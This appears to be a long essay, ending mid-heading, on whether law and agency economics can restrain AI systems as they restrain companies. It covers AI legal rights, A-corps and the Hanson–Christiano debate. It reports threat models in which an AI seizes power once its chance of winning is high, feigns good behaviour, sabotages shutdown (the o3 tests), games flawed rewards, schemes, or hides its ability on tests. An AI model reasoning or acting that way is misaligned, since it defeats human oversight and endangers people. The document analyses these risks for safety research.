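A company can lose money in court because the law lets it own money. An AI system owns nothing, so plaintiffs can sue only the people behind it. A bolder legal defence of the analogy is to give AI systems some of the standing that companies have, including the power to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A system with that standing would stand to lose by breaking the law and to gain by obeying it.

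### Shared law instead of shared values

Hanson set out the basic idea in "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Most of his law and economics students, when he asked what sort of robots they would want, chose weak ones that were short, stupid, short-lived and easily killed. Experts at a workshop would accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups worried about the wrong thing. He argues that people who had to move abroad would look for a country where employers wanted their skills, goods were cheap and nobody was likely to rob or kill them, rather than choose one by how its inhabitants answer survey questions about values.

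Hanson compares robots to immigrants for as long as they are not vastly more capable than people. He thinks people should want them to be law-abiding and also able, because able partners are worth more in trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire. They will have few skills to sell, so they will mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson expects robots to do so if they keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with humans. He does not explain why, but presumably robots that confiscated human property would weaken the rules that protect them from one another.

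*Seek Peace, Not Values*, another post on the blog, replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that a powerful AI system with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson answers that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who share few values. These methods require only that each side can understand the other and knows what behaviour to expect. Different tastes can even help, since two groups compete less for sea views if one prefers mountains. He accepts that war and theft remain possible and that richer beings might outbid people for things they want. He also notes that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to live on. But people, unlike horses, can own things, and Hanson thinks modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants.

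Those property rights are hard to keep secure. A pensioner's savings are safe because police and courts would stop a stronger neighbour from taking them. If the neighbours are more capable than the police, something else has to stop them. One of Hanson's readers made a related complaint, that a shared law must include effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power.

### Why each side might attack

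Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, try to show why even a misaligned AI system might prefer to obey the law. They are much less optimistic than Hanson about current law, under which they expect humans and capable AI systems to end up trying to disable each other.

They trace the problem to the fact that AI is property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would do better with one that shares 80 per cent, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the first, and the law backs it. The system cannot achieve its goals if that happens, so it has a reason to strike first. In the model, each side can either "attack" or "ignore" the other. A human attack means shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it totally. An AI attack means anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI system's first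 in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and end up with 2,000 between them when they could have had 6,000 by ignoring each other.

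The prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. That order depends on the assumptions that the winner takes everything that survives, attackers have an advantage over defenders, and fighting destroys a great deal. The game also treats humanity as one player and AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different game might fit better, such as chicken, in which a mutual attack is the worst result for both sides. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. AI companies already retire old models without a war, but Salib and Goldstein attribute this to the weakness of those models.

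Threatening the AI system with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose this right gave an obedient system 1,500 and the humans who exploited it 3,500. The system would obey, since it would get only 1,000 from a mutual attack. But the result is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to secure obedience. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the system, so no such bargain would work. Humans would also lose something for as long as they respected the right, which gives the system a reason to doubt that they would.

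### Many small trades

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Without a court to enforce the deal, each party does best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back. Enforcement makes keeping the promise the best choice for both, and in the paper's example each gains 3 from every completed exchange. A court could enforce a series of small contracts, each for one vaccine, but a contract not to go to war would be worthless because the winner could destroy the court.

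Each exchange earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for total victory, but trade can continue while an attack can happen only once. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from total victory. If both sides expect to trade for that long, and neither knows in advance which exchange will be the last, neither has a reason to attack.

The system also needs property rights, so that people cannot confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue for harm, so that they cannot dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement, because a system could use them to gain power quickly or hide that it was doing so. They take no firm view on political rights. They note that foreign companies and non-citizens can enforce contracts in American courts, though non-citizens cannot vote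 in many elections.

The figure of 1,667 does not account for discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. According to the paper, discounting would in general only increase the number of exchanges required. But this is true only if the discount stays below 0.06 per cent per exchange. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than attacking would yield. The discount may easily stay low enough if there are thousands of exchanges a day. But the same arithmetic applies to the risk that trade will stop, for example because people have built a better system and no longer want to deal with this one.

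Trade does not remove the bad outcome either. If one side expects the other to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so trade requires each side to believe that the other will cooperate. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People could exploit weak systems, so bargaining with them instead would mean giving up an advantage, which would make it a convincing sign of good faith.

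The paper also cites evidence from human societies. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general claim that trade promotes peace, but all the parties were human, so they are weak evidence of how a far more capable party would behave.

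### When the AI system becomes more likely to win

The defence depends on how capable the AI system is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a system gains 100 from continued trade, 150 from a successful seizure of power and 0 from a failed one. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 150 × p on average, so the system prefers trade while p is below two thirds. With an even chance of success, an attempt is worth 75 and the system keeps trading. With an 80 per cent chance, an attempt is worth 120 and the system tries to seize power, even though its goals and legal rights have not changed.

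Any company's chance of overpowering the rest of humanity is close to zero, so contract and property law have never been tested on an actor with a high chance of doing so. If AI systems keep improving, their chance may rise, and the law would then restrain them less just as they became more dangerous.

Salib and Goldstein answer that the chance of winning isn't the only thing that matters, because greater capability can also make trade more valuable. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires the accountant because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI system that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its servers, so that it could use its scarce computing power for something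 it valued more. If this raised the value of trade in the illustration from 100 to 130, the system would keep trading until its chance of winning reached about 87 per cent.

But comparative advantage shows only that the system would gain something by hiring people, not that it would gain more than it could by taking their power stations and chip factories. If trade were worth only 50, the threshold would fall to one third. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a wage that anyone could live on, as Hanson's example of the horses shows. The paper accepts part of this objection. Humans do not need advanced chips to survive, so a system short of chips might still employ them. But they do need energy, and a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

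People can also make victory less valuable. Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect only 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI system badly and people only modestly. If this reduced the prize in the illustration from 150 to 110, the AI system would need a chance of winning above about 91 per cent to prefer war to trade. If the prize fell below 100, it would prefer trade even if it was certain to win. This looks more promising than relying on comparative advantage, because it would work even if nobody wanted human labour, but people would have to stop the AI system from disabling the device first.

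The proposal would also give AI systems duties. The law could forbid them from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the system escape control, since many breaches would cause no immediate harm. These rules are meant to stop p from rising, but they depend on regulators noticing when a very capable system breaks them.

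No legal right would restrain a system that could easily and reliably defeat humanity. The paper says of that case, "We are dead either way." Its authors think that rights would help with a wide middle range of systems that are dangerous but still have something to lose. In their model, such systems would attack at once without rights, so granting rights could not make a war come sooner and at worst would delay it. They concede that a delay could be harmful, because a system might spend its earnings on becoming more powerful until people could no longer win a war against it. They think that duties and defensive technology could prevent this, and that rights would reduce the risk overall.

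### Counting AI systems

The game treats AI systems as a single player, but a court needs to know which system to punish. Salib and Goldstein leave this problem open, suggesting only that copies of the first highly capable system might act as a single player if they had the same goals and could coordinate. They and the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel later addressed the problem in *How to Count AIs*.

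An AI agent can be harder to identify than a company, which has a registered name and a bank account. The agent might make 17 copies of itself for one errand, consult another company's model and give small jobs to cheap models that soon cease to exist. In the article's opening story, a group of systems like this speeds up a household's internet connection, partly by using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, nobody can tell which system made the decision, or even how many systems there were.

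The article explains why this matters with an example about twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty has done, and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, so courts need to know what the twins want.

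This is much harder to know about copies of an AI system. *How to Count AIs* cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The effect was fairly small, but the article takes it as a sign that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own survival.

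Its solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It would have the ordinary legal powers of a company. Its owner would give a secret digital key to a managing AI system, which could issue limited passes to others. For example, one copy might be allowed to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. Whatever a system did with the key or a pass would count as the A-corp's act. If the act was illegal, a court could take the A-corp's assets, and the A-corp could not use as a defense that a subordinate had acted without permission.

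With this arrangement, a court would not have to work out how many AI systems were involved. The managing system needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and a system with different goals could waste them or do something that leads a court to confiscate them. So the manager has a strong reason to share full control only with systems whose goals match its own. An A-corp whose manager chooses badly will tend to run out of money and stop operating. According to the article, the survivors should behave like single agents with fairly stable goals, and fines could influence them as they do ordinary firms.

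The threat of confiscation works only if AI systems cannot easily get resources in other ways. The article therefore proposes backing compulsory registration by requiring businesses to check an AI system's credentials before dealing with it. Human ownership of A-corps is also in tension with the earlier game, in which trade restrained the AI system because it kept what it earned. If the owners could withdraw the money or close the entity whenever they liked, the system running it would have less to lose by breaking the law.

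### Good behaviour for show

The A-corp partly answers the worry that an AI system might behave well only until it was sure of winning, because it does not require the system to be sincere. *How to Count AIs* predicts that A-corps will obey the law even if none of the AI systems running them care about lawfulness, as long as they would lose resources they need by breaking it. According to the article, a system that secretly copied itself to a hidden server would gain little at first, because the copy would need computing power to run and sellers would prefer customers whose contracts a court would enforce.

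This is a fairly good answer for a system planning an ordinary fraud, because it would still want its assets afterwards, but a weaker one for a system planning to seize power. Years of good behaviour would bring an A-corp more money, computing power and trust, all of which could raise its chance of success, while the threat of confiscation could not grow in the same way. In the illustration, the payoff of 0 for a failed attempt already means losing everything, so a court has no heavier penalty to add once the chance of success passes two thirds.

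### Who would answer for an AI-run company

Chesterman objects in *From Slaves to Synths?* that companies are a poor precedent because their decisions trace back to human beings. Delaware, for example, requires corporate directors to be natural persons. If an employee of an ordinary company commits a crime at work, a court can often punish both the employee and the company. An A-corp would have a human owner, but perhaps no human would have made the decision that led to the crime or even known of it, so a court might be able to reach only the A-corp's assets.

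Chesterman also warns that the legal form would shield the people behind the AI system from liability, and so worsen moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when somebody else bears the losses. Suppose a firm with $100 million puts $1 million into an A-corp, which then does $50 million of harm. If the firm had run the AI system itself and been held liable, it could have paid the victims in full. But because the A-corp was set up with too little money to pay the damages, the firm may lose only its $1 million, and the victims bear the other $49 million.

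*How to Count AIs* favours limited liability for owners, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. The article points out that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they underfund a company or use it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the harmful act would also be liable, as would anyone who had negligently created the AI system. If these safeguards proved too weak, legislators could remove limited liability. That would largely meet the moral hazard objection, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to set up an A-corp voluntarily.

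Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also worries that they would move to wherever regulation was weakest. *How to Count AIs* replies that governments could deny unregistered systems access to important markets and computing power. Giving AI systems legal standing may be a smaller step than it sounds, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations governed by software.

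People might also find it hard to withdraw legal standing once AI systems are part of everyday commerce. Salib and Goldstein consider this the best argument against granting it too early. They reply that if AI systems did something frightening enough, people would soon agree to override their rights. That may well be true, but a capable AI system could foresee it. Trade restrains the system only while it expects to keep its property, so rights that people could revoke overnight would do little to restrain it.

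## Whether a more capable agent is harder to control

A company's managers have to understand a plan before they approve it, so regulators, journalists and rivals of similar ability can usually understand it too. An AI system might think of plans that nobody could understand. People concerned about AI risk argue that this would weaken every restraint that depends on somebody noticing a problem, including the lawsuits and contracts that restrain companies. Hanson replies that economists have spent decades studying agents who know more than their employers, and have not found that clever agents cause worse problems.

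### The best of many ideas

Miles built a simple model of how much a company gains from having many minds work on a task that doesn't divide into parts, such as thinking of a strategy. For such tasks, the company can ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one.

In the model, the quality of each person's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The ideas are independent of one another, and the group always picks the best. The average quality of the winning idea rises with the size of the group as follows:

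| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | 228 |

In his video, Miles gives lower figures of 107 for two people, about 125 for 100 and 135 for 1,000. These would need a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12, not 20. The correct figures are more favourable to companies, but returns still diminish steeply, and going from 100 people to 1,000 adds only 15 points. A group of 1,000 is very good by human standards, since one person working alone would reach 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts, but every idea it has is one that at least one of its members could have had.

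Miles thinks even this is too generous, because colleagues often think alike and somebody has to recognise the best idea. If half the variance in quality were common to the whole group, the best of 100 ideas would average 135 instead of 150. If the ideas were independent but the managers' errors in judging them were as large as the spread in their quality, the idea they picked would also average about 135. With both problems at once, it would average about 120.

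A company is limited by its people's ability to recognise good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to a commentator but more or less won the game. Miles argues that a company of human players would have rejected the move even if someone had suggested it. Judging an idea is usually easier than thinking of it, but it can still be hard. Anyone can tell that a rocket design is bad when the rocket explodes, but telling from the blueprints takes much of the skill needed to design a good one.

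Miles's StarCraft example is out of date. He chose it as a strategy game that people still played better than AI systems, but DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professional players by 2019. His point about companies still holds, because a company without AI could do no better than hire the best human player.

The limits of human ability restrict what a company can do, and they also protect outsiders. A company that uses AI may get ideas beyond those limits, but the managers who approve them still have only human abilities. They can reject whatever they do not understand and lose much of the benefit, or trust a system whose plans they cannot check. Economists would call the second choice a principal-agent problem.

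### Hanson's case for clever agents

Hanson discussed this problem in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a blog post replying to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a two-part catastrophe in which no single system takes its makers by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. It helps less with goals they cannot measure, such as working out whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. The measures gradually diverge from what people care about. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints while giving the public a false sense of security.

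In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence and game whatever standard people use to judge them. People lose control when many of these systems fail at about the same time. An automated company, for instance, "may just take the money and run".

Hanson treats this as a claim about agency rents, which are the agents' excess earnings. He also considers agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what they wanted. He finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so if AI systems do twice as much for people, people's gains and losses both roughly double. As he understands it, Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up far worse off than before. Hanson knows of nothing in the academic literature on agency that supports this.

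That literature does say what makes agents hard to manage. According to Hanson, it is harder when:

- agents can hide more of their information and actions;
- results are noisy, or depend only loosely on effort;
- either side is impatient or dislikes risk;
- the agent is hard to replace;
- principals can threaten more extreme outcomes;
- agents can easily coordinate with one another.

Intelligence is not on the list. Economists typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, which Hanson takes to mean infinitely smart, and the rents in their models are still modest. His example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off, and suspects the opposite.

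*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives this some formal support. A highly capable agent can reach opportunities that its principal cannot, so it may be rational to use one even if it is somewhat misaligned. But the agent may also get into worse situations than the principal would ever have faced, and then it may be rational not to use the agent even if the principal trusts its judgement. For example, an able general might start a war that the young king he serves would never have started.

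### Where an agency rent comes from

A small version of the standard model shows what determines the rent. A principal wants a project to succeed. The agent can work, which costs it 10, or shirk, which costs nothing. The project succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the agent works and 40 per cent if it shirks. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and pays a bonus, B, if it did. The principal cannot fine the agent for a failure, which is a standard assumption, as Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*.

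The agent will work if doing so pays at least as well as shirking:

0.8B − 10 ≥ 0.4B

The smallest bonus that achieves this is 25. The agent then receives 20 on average and spends 10 on effort, so it keeps a rent of 10. A principal who could watch the agent work would pay it 10 and leave it no rent.

Now suppose that an agent that shirks still succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Success is now only weak evidence that the agent worked, so the bonus has to rise to 100. The agent receives 80 on average and keeps a rent of 70, seven times as much as before, although it is no cleverer and its work is no harder. In general, if effort costs c and raises the chance of success from q to p, the bonus is c / (p − q) and the rent is q times the bonus.

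The principal may decide that this is too much to pay. In the second case, effort raises the chance of success by ten percentage points and costs 10, so it is worthwhile overall if a success is worth more than 100. But the principal has to pay 80 on average for those ten points, and so will pay for effort only if a success is worth more than 800. If a success is worth between 100 and 800, the principal lets the agent shirk, and worthwhile work does not get done. This is an agency failure in Hanson's sense, and the loss is real but far less than a catastrophe.

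Greater ability could raise or lower the rent. If the agent found the work easier and its effort cost fell to 5, the rent in the first case would fall from 10 to 5. If it became better at getting acceptable results without doing the work properly, the first case would turn into the second. Hanson says that smarter agents are no more problematic "all else equal", but a more capable agent may also be able to hide more and may be harder to replace.

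The model also cannot show what extra intelligence does, because its perfectly rational agent has only two options, and a genius and a fairly sensible person would choose the same one. The losses are modest partly because the worst thing the agent can do is shirk, which still produces a success 40 or 70 per cent of the time.

### Actions that nobody listed

Dütting and colleagues describe a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. The principal gets the best worst-case guarantee by giving the agent a fixed share of the value it produces.

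The first case shows why this helps. Suppose a success is worth 100 and earns the agent a bonus of 25. The agent can secure 10 for itself by working, so it will prefer an unlisted action only if that pays at least 10 on average, which requires at least a 40 per cent chance of earning the bonus. The principal therefore keeps, on average, at least 40 per cent of the remaining 75, or 30, whatever action the agent thinks of. This supports Hanson, because an agent that shares in the principal's gains has a reason to use its cleverness to benefit them both.

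But the guarantee assumes that the principal can measure success correctly and that the worst possible result is worth zero, not a negative amount. Suppose the agent finds a free way to make a failure look like a success. It then collects 25 every time instead of the 10 it would net by working, and the principal loses 25 instead of gaining the expected 60. If the trick also does damage outside the project, the model puts no limit on the loss. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a trick, and a less capable principal is less likely to notice it.

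Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made a similar point in their 2020 assessment of Hanson's argument, which included comments from him and Christiano. Most of the models they reviewed assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, unlike the principal in the scenarios that Bostrom and Yudkowsky made famous. In an example from Stuart Russell, someone asks an AI system to reverse ocean acidification, and it invents a catalyst that does so by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards an agent for something this harmful. He suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such models because the conclusion is so immediate, and said that nobody should take the literature to mean that such things cannot happen.

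Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two. Economists who study limited rationality usually limit both sides equally or make the agent less rational, because they are often interested in firms that exploit people's mistakes. So few of the thousands of papers Hanson cites deal with the gap in ability that worries AI risk proponents.

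Hanson answered that every area of economics faces the same complaint, that its conclusions depend on modeling assumptions nobody can prove. He had said that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that if this caused many serious problems that existing models could not explain, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. In his view, either AI will involve unawareness of a very different kind or scale, or his critics should produce the better models themselves.

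Everyday experience supports Hanson better than the models do. People hire doctors, lawyers and fund managers whose work they cannot judge, and it rarely ruins them. But those agents are about as intelligent as their clients, other professionals can check their work, and the police can arrest them. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the past counts against a scenario with unprecedented unawareness, but replied that such unawareness follows fairly naturally if AI systems become far more intelligent than people in a short time. Hanson does not expect this, and much of their disagreement is therefore about the pace of progress rather than agency.

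### Growing richer and losing control

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario needs enormous agency rents, he said it does not. He expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents and people to become richer, at least in absolute terms. In his scenario, the trouble comes later, because these rents make AI systems collectively powerful and give humanity a competitor it did not have before. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to conflict.

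An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose people start with wealth of 1,000 and AI systems with nothing. Each project brings people 60, of which they spend 55, and brings the AI systems a rent of 10, all of which they save. After 200 projects, people and AI systems each have 2,000. People have doubled their wealth and received six times as much as the AI systems from every project, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

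Economic models of agency measure the rent an agent receives but not what the agent does with it afterwards. As Carlier and Davidson point out, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the shooting does not count as an agency rent. Hanson's post mentions that AI systems could save, accumulate wealth and eventually control most capital. He calls this a well-known concern, but says that it is not Christiano's. Christiano's answer suggests that it is very close to what he had in mind, so the two disagree less about rents than the exchange first implied. Hanson's reading was still reasonable, since Christiano had written of companies turning to extortion and theft, which does not sound like a world where people are better off.

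The example requires AI systems to keep what they earn, which they cannot do while the law treats them as property. A system that people switch off after each task also cannot carry anything over to the next one. But a system might extract rents other than money, such as by using spare computing power for its own purposes or collecting information that gives it influence over people. An owner who knew how much the assigned work should have cost would see the extra computing in the electricity bill.

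### Ministers who deposed their kings

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, objected that real child monarchs have not always done so well. Edward V of England was twelve, the same age as Hanson's imaginary child, when his protector took the throne as Richard III. Edward probably died soon afterwards on Richard's orders. Athitayawong, aged ten, reigned for 36 days before the chief administrator of the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya deposed him. Armstrong also mentioned the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, though he was already an adult.

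These cases do not show that clever ministers are more dangerous than stupid ones. Armstrong chose them because they ended badly, and ministers and generals have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. Testing Hanson's claim would require comparing how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones, and checking whether abler ministers were more likely to take them. Richard owed his success at least as much to armed men and custody of the king as to his intelligence.

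Armstrong's main point is that economists mostly study agents in places with strong institutions, where courts punish agents for egregious conduct. In politics, agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. He concludes that Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson agree that nearly all the models assume enforceable contracts. They think this is realistic if AI systems are about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also expect people to promptly stop using AI systems if contracts with them prove unenforceable. But a system that kept its contracts until it was strong enough to break them would give its users no reason to stop. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the history of rulers killed by their own guards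 may be a closer parallel than most of the economics.

A monarch can also lose control while keeping the throne. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an article on AI that helps managers make decisions, draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If an AI system draws up the list of options and describes the trade-offs, it can acquire real authority even though a manager still signs every decision. Similarly, a child monarch who signs whatever the ministers propose may be content and may even grow rich. Hanson's example is about whether the child is better off, so it doesn't address Christiano's concern about who is running the kingdom.

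*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) provides a model of the kind that Hanson asked for. It treats people and an AI system as two parties bargaining over an agreement, with conflict as the alternative. As the system becomes more capable, it depends less on people, loses less from a conflict and can inflict more damage in one. Beyond a certain point, the alignment required of the system rises towards perfection, so a small mismatch that would do little harm in a weak system becomes unacceptable in a strong one.

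This is close to the opposite of Hanson's expectation that losses grow in proportion to gains, but the paper assumes these effects of capability rather than deriving them. Anyone who doubts that a more capable system would need people less can reject the conclusion. The model also replaces the enforceable contract of the older literature with a bargain backed by threats, so it starts from the conditions under which Armstrong says Hanson's argument fails.

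### Applying the theory to AI agents

Researchers were already treating alignment as an agency problem before 2025. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed using economists' work on contracts that cannot cover every situation. In 2025 and 2026, many more researchers applied agency theory to AI agents, and some tested it on real models.

The first difficulty is that bonuses and penalties may have no effect on AI agents. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that these agents do not value money, freedom or reputation by default. Developers could train an agent to care about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to solve. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes when its contract changes, instead of assuming that it will respond in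 its own best interest. Carlier and Davidson were less concerned, because computing power could replace wages in most models without changing the results much.

Kolt also observes that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. For example, a customer service agent may misstate a company's policies when asked an unfamiliar question. Such failures should become rarer as agents improve, so in this respect greater ability helps the principal, as Hanson would expect.

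The standard theory works best when a business runs the AI agent and wants to be paid. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much text it may generate for each task. If the customer pays by the amount of text, the agent has a reason to be long-winded or to use a cheap model. They instead give the agent a fixed share of the value of its answers, and it switches from the cheap model to the better one once that share is large enough. They fitted the theory to six pairs of openly available models on mathematics problems and exam questions from many subjects. When simple learning programs played the customer and the agent, both settled close to the behaviour the theory predicted.

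This is encouraging for Hanson, but the customer in these tests could measure the accuracy of the answers. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that the agent's earnings fall steadily as the principal runs more tests on its work. If the principal can afford an inspection that reveals which model the agent used, the problem disappears. In the worked model, testing widens the gap between the expected earnings of an honest agent and a shirking one.

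But testing may not keep up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) adds that monitoring becomes impractical once it takes longer than doing the task. Kolt discusses using other AI systems as monitors, but they could fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

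There is also some direct evidence that greater ability can make things worse. In a preprint of *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt quotes a 2022 finding about AI agents whose designers had specified the reward wrongly. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed measure and lower on what the designers wanted. This is the same faked success as in the earlier example, and it contradicts the idea that a smarter agent is never the problem. The researchers could see the damage because they knew the true goal and could compare the two scores, but a principal with only the flawed measure would see an agent that kept getting better.

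Market pressure may only partly correct an AI agent's misalignment. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an agent that cares about its firm's expected profit but also about a score it can raise by diverting computing power to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance evaluations instead of delivering the software. Because the agent cares about profit, prices and wages influence how much it diverts. But when losses become more likely, useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, so the agent diverts more when the firm can least afford it.

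An agent may also scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals that its principal does not share. Rauba and colleagues argue that economists already have names for two forms of scheming. An AI system that secretly works against its principal is a case of hidden action, like an agent who shirks. One that pretends to be aligned until its developer releases it is a case of hidden type, like a used car whose seller conceals its defects. Economists recommend closer monitoring or pay by results for hidden action, and screening for hidden type.

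*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) considers a designer who must decide how much freedom to give an AI system without knowing how capable or biased it is. The designer can test the system, which cannot fake ability it lacks but can hide ability by failing on purpose. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can safely give more freedom to those that pass harder tests, and a strong system gains nothing by hiding its ability. If more capable systems are more biased, the designer would want to restrict the strongest ones most, which would give them a reason to do badly on the tests.

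## Companies that no longer depend on people

A company can act only through people, and AI risk proponents think this is a large part of why corporations have been tolerable. They expect companies to become able to act without people as AI systems take over the work. Optimists such as Hanson can reply that whatever restrains a firm also restrains the AI systems in it. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the work people still do.

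### What human staff prevent

Employees sometimes report wrongdoing or refuse to take part in it. Yudkowsky accepts that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world. Tobacco companies kept plenty of staff while their products killed millions of customers, so employees will evidently tolerate a great deal of harm to strangers. But even these companies consist entirely of people, who might resist a plan that would kill them too, such as turning everyone into paperclips.

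Employees also have little standing to object from within. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that corporate law has no equivalent of a loyal opposition, and that companies generally expect employees who disagree with management to resign rather than speak up. Resigning puts pressure on a company only if it needs the employee.

Managers have to worry about their own punishment as well as the company's. Yudkowsky imagines a company that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The company might gain a lot, but the people who arranged the killing would bear most of the legal risk and receive only some of the benefit.

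Staff and managers also want different things. A finance director may want the sales director's job, while the sales director wants this year's bonus and an engineer wants a quiet life. These conflicts waste a lot of effort, but they also make it hard for a company to pursue a harmful aim single-mindedly for years. Yudkowsky observes that companies sometimes act as if they wanted to survive and sometimes as if their executives were lazy, and that nobody in them will do literally anything to keep the company alive.

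A company needs human workers and customers, which gives them influence even if nobody in charge has a conscience or fears prison. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Paradigm for Understanding Shareholder Disenfranchisement* (2026) compares both groups to the metics of ancient Athens, free-born foreigners who paid taxes and served in the army but had no part in politics. Employees provide labour and customers provide revenue, but corporate law gives neither a formal say in how the company is run. Germany is a partial exception, since workers there elect some members of large companies' supervisory boards. Workers and customers have influence mostly because they can leave, and corporate law would not preserve that influence if the company stopped needing them.

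### One firm in three stages

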